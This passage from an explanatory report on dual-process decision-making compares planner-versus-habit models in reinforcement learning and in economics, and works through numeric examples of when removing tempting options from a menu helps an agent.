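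In a test of the idea, four simulated agents had to locate a radio transmitter on a grid with obstacles. Passing through gates that gave a clear line to the target earned a Pavlovian reward of 5, while entering an area without GPS lost 5. In 60 runs, agents with Pavlovian cues learned to complete the mission sooner than those without, and agents with all three parts did best.

The experiment provides good evidence that helpful cues can speed up learning, but little evidence about arbitration. The model-based part was Dyna-Q. The researchers compared agents with and without each component, but they did not compare arbitration rules and left more sophisticated arbitration to future work. They also chose cues that pointed in the right direction, so it is unclear how the agents would handle misleading ones.

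Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, obtain a habit by making one network simpler than the other. A default network suggests an action and a control network can override it. Both train on a single objective:

expected reward − λ · [complexity of the default + departure from the default]

In one simulation, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and one place was the goal more often. With both networks working, the agent followed the cue. When the researchers disabled the control network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more common goal, even though the default network had always received the same information as the control network. This closely resembles the driver who heads for the old house when distracted, except that the default network has no outdated value to correct. The default network ignores the cue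 because using it would make the network more complex.

### When a difference of estimate becomes a difference of aim

AlphaZero's network and search don't pass the full-information test, because they serve the same reward and training brings them closer together. Moskovitz and colleagues' networks would still give different outputs for the rarer goal, but their aims don't differ either. Without the objective's penalty for complexity, the default network would learn to follow the cue too.

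A shield and a learner can have different aims because a safety rule is stricter than a penalty. Jin and colleagues' agent loses 1 point for each step and 50 for a collision, and gains 50 at the goal. Suppose a shortcut saves two steps but has a 1% chance of a collision that ends the trip. The learner would save 2 points against an expected loss of about 1, so it would take the shortcut no matter how much experience it had. A shield that permits no risk would always block it. If the learner's reward didn't count collisions at all, the shield and the learner would disagree even more often.

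A fixed bonus for a cue can have a similar effect. If the Pavlovian part of Guidi and colleagues' agent kept adding 5 for passing through a gate, it would favor the gate even on a mission where the detour lost 3. A bonus that reflected only the gate's expected benefit to the mission would fall as the agent learned that the gate didn't help.

A difference in discounting would also be enough to make a search and a network prefer different moves. Suppose one chess move gives a 60% chance of winning in five moves and another gives a 90% chance of winning in twenty, with a draw otherwise. AlphaZero's search, which does not discount, would value these at 0.6 and 0.9. A network trained to discount by 0.95 per move would value them at 0.46 and 0.32, and would favor the quicker chance even if its estimates of the odds were exact.

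Different training data would not by itself give a network a different aim. A network trained only on cautious games might undervalue a sacrifice, but playing more sacrifices would correct the error. If the designer rewarded the network for matching cautious players' moves rather than for winning, more data would make it a better imitator, but its choices would still differ from those of a search for winning moves.

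Shields and masks are one-sided on the control test, because the learner can never take an action they block. AlphaZero is a less clear case. Its search can override the network's initial recommendation, as it does after 100 simulations in the example. After 25 simulations, however, A still has more visits even though the search values B at 0.6 and A at 0.2, so a program that had to move then would probably play A. The network's recommendation can therefore briefly outweigh the search's results. The Curious Meta-Controller passes more clearly, since either controller can choose the action when the two would choose differently.

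None of these agents could give up reward to remove one of its own options, so the experiments don't show that any would pass the commitment test. In shielded and masked learners, the designer alone makes the commitment.

Moskovitz and colleagues' agent comes closest. They trained it on the Stroop task, in which a person has to name the ink color of a word, such as "red" printed in blue, instead of reading the word aloud. When the agent could choose between two sets of trials, it preferred the one in which word and color conflicted less often. It chose to face fewer trials where it had to override its default, as a dieter might choose a restaurant without cake. But the agent gave up nothing to avoid the conflict, because both sets allowed the same responses and the easier one had no lower reward.

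## When a planner gains by removing the habit's options

In shielded and masked learners, the designer decides which actions the habit can take. A planner removing options from its own habit would face the same decision, and the right choice depends on how the habit affects the agent's actions. The same removal can help an agent that overrides its habit by effort and harm one whose habit sometimes takes over. The conditions and worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is named.

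Suppose a student opens a laptop every evening. The planner values working on an essay at 10, reading the news at 4 and playing a game at 0. The student's habits have strengths of 1 for the essay, 3 for the news and 2 for the game. Software can block the news, the game or both, and a blocked option is unavailable to both the planner and the habits.

Q(a) is the planner's value for action a, h(a) is the strength of the habit for that action, and V is the value the planner expects from a menu after allowing for the habit. Removing an action is worthwhile if it raises V by more than the planner gives up to remove it. A planner that ignored the habit would value every menu that includes the essay at 10, so it would never block anything.

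### When overriding the habit takes effort

In the dual-self model, the agent can always do what the planner prefers, but at a cost. With habit strength in place of immediate pleasure, the menu is worth

V = max [Q(a) − k · (h_max − h(a))]

where h_max is the strength of the strongest habit on the menu and k is the cost per unit of strength overridden. With k = 1, the essay is worth 10 − (3 − 1) = 8 and the news is worth 4, so the student works on the essay. Blocking the news leaves the game as the strongest habit, which reduces the cost to 1 and raises the menu's value to 9. Blocking only the game changes nothing, because the news still sets the cost.

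More generally, removing an action can help the agent only if that action has the strongest habit. If the agent would not have chosen it, the chosen action is still available, so removal can help only by lowering h_max. Removing an action that the agent would have chosen can also help under this condition, as with the diner who gives in to the cake. This also holds for convex costs, as long as the cost depends only on the strongest option and the chosen one.

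In *Temptation*, a survey of economic models, Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011) explain that the Set-Betweenness axiom has the same implication, that adding an option does no harm if something already on the menu is more tempting. They also discuss a dieter for whom this fails. She ranks a menu of only broccoli first, then broccoli and chocolate, then broccoli and potato chips, and all three last. Adding chocolate to a menu that already has chips makes it worse for her, which could not happen if only the most tempting snack mattered.

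One explanation is that she doesn't know which snack she will crave. Suppose broccoli is worth 10 and she always eats it, but she is equally likely to crave chocolate, which lowers that value by 3 when she resists it, or chips, which lower it by 4. Having broccoli and chocolate available is then worth 8.5 on average, broccoli and chips 8, and all three 6.5. The values would be the same if she craved both snacks every evening, each half as strongly, and the reductions from resisting them added up. In either case, removing each snack helps, so a planner whose habits respond to changing cues should also consider habits other than the one that is strongest on average.

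### When the habit sometimes takes over

The driver's habit controls the turn when the driver is distracted, and no effort at that moment prevents it. If the habit takes over with probability p and carries out its favorite action f, the menu is worth

V = (1 − p) · max Q(a) + p · Q(f)

*A "Dual Self" Representation for Stochastic Temptation* (Chatterjee and Krishna, 2009) presents an economic version in which an "alter ego" appears at random and makes the choice. The alter ego has its own preferences, but the formula requires only a prediction of what the habit will do.

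With p = 0.4, the student's menu is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. Blocking the news lowers it to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.0, because the habit then leads the student to the game. Blocking both the news and the game raises it to 10, because only the essay is left.

If f is not the planner's own best action, removing it changes the menu's value by

p · [Q(f′) − Q(f)]

where f′ is the habit's next choice. Removing the habit's favorite therefore helps only if the planner prefers what the habit would do instead. The driver's gain of 1.8 from closing the old road follows the same rule.

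Blocking both the news and the game gains the student 2.4, but blocking only the news makes things worse and blocking only the game has no effect. A student who tries one block at a time could easily conclude, wrongly, that blocking doesn't help. Blocking the game first avoids the temporary loss.

This assumes that p stays the same, but changing the menu may make the student pay more attention. If blocking the news reduced p to 0.1, the menu would be worth 9, even though the habit now favored the game. Blocking the news would help as long as p fell below 0.24. A planner therefore needs to know which option the habit will choose next and whether removing an option changes how often the habit takes over.

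### When planning and habit share the choice

In models of the two-step task, both controllers contribute to every choice. Suppose the student chooses action a with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of w · Q(a) + (1 − w) · h(a), where w is the weight on planning. The menu's value is the average of Q over these probabilities. If removing action x rescales the others in proportion, the value changes by

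π(x) / (1 − π(x)) · [V − Q(x)]

where π(x) is the probability of choosing x before its removal. The change is positive exactly when the planner values x below the menu's current average. The strength of the habit affects the size of the gain, through π(x), and it also affects the average itself.

With w = 0.2, the student works on the essay 36% of the time, reads the news 53% of the time and plays the game 11% of the time. The menu is worth 5.7 on average, so removing either distraction helps. It is worth 7.7 without the news and 6.4 without the game.

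Whether blocking an action helps can depend on which other actions remain available. With w = 0, habit alone sets the probabilities and the average is only 3.6. The news is worth more than that, so blocking it lowers the average to 2.7. If the student blocks the game first, however, the average rises to 4.7, which is more than the news is worth, so blocking the news then helps too.

Even an agent with no habit gains a little from a smaller menu if it sometimes chooses at random. With w = 1, the student almost always works on the essay, and removing the other options is worth about 0.015. So if an agent is willing to give up a little for a shorter menu, that is weak evidence of a second controller.

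A related kind of agent has a default policy and loses utility by departing from it. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, treat the loss as an information cost, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's policy and its default. Moskovitz and colleagues use the same measure for their control network's departures from its habit-like default. If the default gives action a the probability π₀(a), and λ is the cost per unit of divergence, the best policy yields

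F = λ · log Σ π₀(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

after the information cost. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes this quantity, the free energy, as the guaranteed utility that the agent would accept in place of the decision. If the default rescales its remaining probabilities after a removal, action x should go when Q(x) is below F. The reason is the same as for the mixture, because e^(F/λ) is an average of e^(Q/λ), and dropping a below-average item raises an average.

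Suppose habit strengths alone set the student's default probabilities at 9% for the essay, 67% for the news and 24% for the game. With λ = 5, the best policy earns 5.3 on average and has an information cost of 0.9, so the menu is worth 4.4. The news is worth 4, slightly less than the menu, so blocking it raises the menu's value to 5.0. With λ = 10, departing from the default carries a larger penalty and the menu is worth only 3.9, so blocking the news would lower the menu's value.

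Removing an option can help only if the default is rescaled, because removal alone takes away a possible action without making any other action easier. If the software blocks the news but the student's default still leads there two evenings in three, the student loses the option and still has to suppress the habit every evening. With λ = 5, the menu's value then falls to −0.5. A new block may therefore do little good until the default has adjusted to it.

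The table compares the four mechanisms using the same planner values and habit strengths.

| How the habit affects action | All three options | News blocked | Game blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly override, k = 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Takeover, p = 0.4 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 10 |
| Weighted mixture, w = 0.2 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Information cost, λ = 5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 10 |

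Blocking everything but the essay is best in every row because the planner is certain that the essay is the best choice every evening. Real planners usually have to decide what to block before they know what will happen that evening.

### Commitment against flexibility

Ali (2011), in *Learning Self-Control*, studies a planner that must choose a menu before it knows the day's cost of an activity such as exercise. Exercising has a long-run benefit b and a cost s that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The planner can commit to exercising or leave the choice to a doer who sees the day's cost.

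The planner would want to exercise whenever s is below b. The doer exercises only when s is below θb, where θ is the doer's type, a number between 0 and 1. A lower θ means a stronger temptation to skip. Commitment is worth b − 1/2 a day on average, and flexibility is worth

θb² − (θb)²/2

which counts b − s on the days when the doer exercises and 0 on the others.

With b = 0.8, commitment is worth 0.30. Flexibility is worth 0.24 with a doer of type 0.5 and about 0.32 with a doer of type 0.9, so the planner should bind the first doer but not the second.

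A doer who always followed the planner's wishes would also earn about 0.32. Commitment falls 0.02 short of this because the agent exercises even when the cost is above 0.8, perhaps because of illness. The type 0.5 doer falls 0.08 short because it skips exercise whenever the cost is between 0.4 and 0.8. The type 0.9 doer skips only when the cost is between 0.72 and 0.8, where exercise is barely worth its cost, so it loses only about 0.003.

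In Ali's model, the planner does better with flexibility when b is less than 1/(2 − θ). If b = 0.8, θ must be above 0.75. The planner can therefore do better by leaving the doer free even if the doer is tempted in the wrong direction every day, because the doer has information that the planner lacks.

Some habits lack this information. The type 0.5 doer exercises on the 40% of days when the cost is lowest. A habit that made the agent exercise on a random 40% of days would yield only 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so half of the type 0.5 doer's value comes from choosing low-cost days. The case for flexibility is weaker when a habit responds only to the time or place, unless the planner itself can use the extra options once it sees the day's cost.

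A machine's designer can sometimes block an action for the habit alone, which removes much of this dilemma. If the planner sees the cost on the days when it is in control, it can still skip exercise on those days, while the habit cannot skip it at all. The habit's information about the cost would still go unused.

Experiments suggest that many people don't value commitment highly. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe one by Casari (2009), in which people chose between $100 sooner and $110 later. When both payments were delayed further, 65% of participants switched to the larger one. Of those who switched, 61.5% chose to commit to the larger payment when doing so was free, but only 17.9% did when it reduced the $110 by $2. Some who didn't commit may have valued flexibility, and others may not have expected to change their minds. A test that requires people to give something up would find far fewer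 cases of conflict than one that only looks for reversals.

### What a committed planner cannot learn

Ali mainly asks what happens when the planner doesn't know the doer's type. Suppose the planner thinks the doer has an 85% chance of being type 0.9 and a 15% chance of being type 0.5. A type 0.9 doer exercises on 72% of days and a type 0.5 doer on 40%, so each choice is evidence about the type.

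If the planner considers only the next day's payoff, it should leave the doer free as long as the chance of type 0.9 is above about 78%. After a single skipped day, that chance falls from 85% to about 73%, so the planner binds the doer. From then on the agent exercises every day whatever the doer's type, so the planner gets no further evidence about the type. A type 0.9 doer skips 28% of days, so a planner facing one has a 28% chance of binding it after the first day and never releasing it.

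In this model, a planner that makes the opposite mistake and trusts a type 0.5 doer will leave the doer free, keep seeing skipped days and almost surely commit in the end. Ali therefore predicts that experienced people will sometimes live by rules stricter than they need. A more patient planner is less likely to end up with needlessly strict rules, because it will put up with more bad days to learn the doer's type. Ali proves that the loss from not knowing the type disappears as the planner approaches perfect patience.

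Closing the driver's old road preserved a mistake in the habit, but here the mistake is in what the planner believes about the habit. One removal can cause both problems, so that the habit goes uncorrected and the planner can't tell whether it still needs correcting.

Too much trust can also persist if the planner gets no feedback about costs. Suppose the planner sees exercise on 40% of days. The doer could be type 0.5 with costs between 0 and 1, or type 0.9 with costs between 0.32 and 1.32. Both behave identically, but only the first needs binding. In Ali's example, a planner that starts out optimistic enough would never bind a type 0.5 doer. If the planner does get information about costs, even late, it eventually learns the truth.

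A penalty can work better than removing the option. In one of Ali's examples, the planner pays a deposit and gets a prize x back if the doer exercises. If the doer responds to the prize, it exercises when s is below θb + x. For a type 0.5 doer with b = 0.8, a prize of 0.4 makes it exercise exactly when the planner would want it to. The doer then earns the prize on 80% of days, so a deposit of 0.32 breaks even on average. The planner gets the full 0.32 a day instead of the 0.30 from commitment, and it keeps learning about the doer's type because the doer still has a choice. With the same prize, a type 0.9 doer would exercise every day, so the planner would soon be able to tell the two types apart.

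This works only if the prize influences the doer. A habit with cached values would need time to learn about the prize, and a habit that stores no values would not respond to it at all. Someone in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode would take the drug even if it meant losing the deposit. For such agents, removing the action may be the only commitment that works.

Partial commitment is easy to arrange for saving. People can put some of their wealth in assets that are hard to sell, which caps their spending without fixing the amount. A doer with a strong urge to spend will always spend up to the limit, whereas a more restrained one will sometimes spend less, so the planner can learn the doer's type from its spending. Ali proves that in his savings model the planner eventually commits as well as if it had known the type from the start.

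### Costs, mistakes and lost experience

Pruning itself takes some planning, because the student has to work out which habits will take over, how often, and what they will lead to once the software is running. If the habit takes over with probability 0.4, blocking both distractions gains 2.4 an evening, so five evenings make up for planning effort equivalent to a loss of 12. Blocking them may also save effort later, because the student has nothing left to decide when only the essay is available.

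The gain is smaller if the student has another way to stop the habit. Suppose close attention keeps the habit from taking over but lowers the value of each evening by 1. The full menu is then worth 9, so blocking both distractions gains only 1 an evening and takes 12 evenings to break even. Benhabib and Bisin's limit on the value of removing an impulse arises for the same reason.

A planner with a wrong model can also remove the wrong options. Suppose the tutor has dropped most of the essay from the course, so it is now worth 3, but the student's planner still values it at 10. The planner expects to gain 2.4 by blocking both distractions, but blocking them actually lowers the menu's value from 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4 to 3. The habit partly protected the student from the planner's mistake, as the investor's habit of holding a cautious portfolio did after a good year.

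If the planner knows that it might be wrong, its expected values already include this uncertainty, so it needs no separate allowance in a single choice. But a planner that picks the option with the highest of several noisy estimates will tend to overestimate that option's value. It will then overestimate how much it loses when habit takes over, and therefore how much it gains from pruning.

When the same choice comes up repeatedly, the planner should also consider what it could learn from an option before removing it. Suppose the game is not available and the planner is unsure how much reading the news is worth. There is a 20% chance that it is worth 12, perhaps because it supplies material for the essay, and an 80% chance that it is worth 2. The average is still 4. Blocking the news from the first evening guarantees 10 an evening.

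Suppose instead that reading the news once reveals its true value. The student gives up 6 on average that evening. If the news is worth 12, the student keeps it and gets 12 each evening afterwards. If it is worth 2, the student blocks it and gets 10. The average afterwards is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.4 an evening, which is 0.4 more than blocking the news from the start, so it takes 15 evenings to make up for the initial loss. With fewer evenings left, the student should block the news without trying it.

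The case for trying an option is weaker if one trial reveals little or does lasting damage. Nobody should take an addictive drug to find out whether the planner has undervalued it. In machines, a simulation or a supervised trial may provide the experience more safely.

### Can menu choices reveal the mechanism?

A planner or an outside adviser needs to know which mechanism is at work, because blocking the news helps under costly override and does harm under takeover. The most obvious evidence, what the person would give up for a smaller menu, does not always distinguish the two. The diner who fought a craving and the driver whose attention lapsed ranked their menus in the same order, and *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (Dekel and Lipman, 2012) proves that the problem is much more general than that example.

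Dekel and Lipman compare Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which people can resist temptation but lose some utility by doing so, with a random version of Strotz's model. In the random version, the later self takes what it likes most, and the earlier self is unsure what that will be. Dekel and Lipman show that the random model can also produce every ranking of menus that Gul and Pesendorfer's model produces.

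Let u be the commitment utility and v the temptation utility, and suppose the later self picks the option with the highest v + A · u. A is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that sets how much the later self shares the earlier self's concerns. The average u of the chosen option then equals the menu's value in Gul and Pesendorfer's model.

Gul and Pesendorfer's diner valued the menu with both dishes at 7. In the random model with the same utilities (u = 10 and v = 0 for the vegetarian dish, u = 4 and v = 3 for the hamburger), she prefers the vegetarian dish when 10A is greater than 3 + 4A, that is, when A is above 0.5. She therefore eats each dish half the time, and the menu is again worth 7 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4).

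The same construction reproduces the whole costly-override row of the student's table. If v is habit strength, the student reads the news when A is below one third, so the full menu is worth 10 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 8. If the software blocks the news, the student plays the game only when A is below 0.1, and the menu is worth 9. Blocking the news raises the menu's value because lapses become rarer, even though each one is worse.

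That offset is missing when the habit takes over with a fixed probability. Menu choices can therefore distinguish costly override from a takeover that happens 40% of the time whatever is on the menu. A student who would give something up to block only the news fits the costly override model, while one who would give something up to keep the news available fits the fixed-probability model. Dekel and Lipman likewise note that a model with a constant takeover probability is a special case of random temptation and cannot reproduce all cases of costly self-control.

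They also prove a partial converse. If the strength of temptation varies smoothly enough, a random-lapse model gives the same ranking of menus as some model of costly self-control with uncertain temptation, so collecting more menu rankings would not distinguish the two.

The two diners differ in what they later choose from the menu. The diner with costly self-control always eats the vegetarian dish, whereas the diner with random lapses eats the hamburger half the time. If two such people rank single options alike and make the same choices from every menu, the one with costly self-control wants commitment at least as much as the other, and sometimes more, because that person loses as much by giving in and also has to make an effort to resist.

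Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, collected both kinds of evidence in a laboratory experiment. Before doing a tedious task, participants ranked menus with and without access to a story they might be tempted to read during it. A random procedure then decided which menu they got, so some who had wanted no access to the story had to do the task with it available.

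Between a quarter and a third of participants ranked the menus as people would if they found self-control effortful, and virtually all of those who then faced the temptation resisted it. If they had wanted the story removed because they expected to read it, they should often have read it, so this is good evidence against frequent lapses in that group. It is weaker evidence about habits, because the participants had no history of reading the story during the task. A comparable test for habit would train people to respond to a cue, let them give up some reward to remove the trained response as an option, and then observe what they did when it was still available.

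### Gains without a difference of aim

All these conditions use the planner's values to judge outcomes and the habit strengths only to predict what the agent will do, so they don't depend on why the student's habit of reading the news has a strength of 3. The strength could be a cached value from a time when the news was more useful, a link strengthened by repetition alone, or the preference of a short-sighted self. In all three cases, with p = 0.4, the planner gains 2.4 by blocking both distractions, so it can gain from pruning even when its aims don't differ from the habit's. The same is true when overriding the habit takes attention rather than requiring the agent to forgo pleasure.

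The source of the habit does affect how long the software has to stay on. The student could eventually uninstall it if the habit stores no values and fades with disuse, but not if the habit comes from a cached value that blocking preserves or from a short-sighted self's preference.

What the strengths measure also affects who gains. If they measure what a short-sighted self enjoys, that self gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 an evening from the full menu and only 1 when both distractions are gone. If its enjoyment counts as much as the planner's values, this loss of 0.8 reduces the net gain from 2.4 to 1.6. If the strengths only record how often the student has done each thing, there is no loss to subtract.
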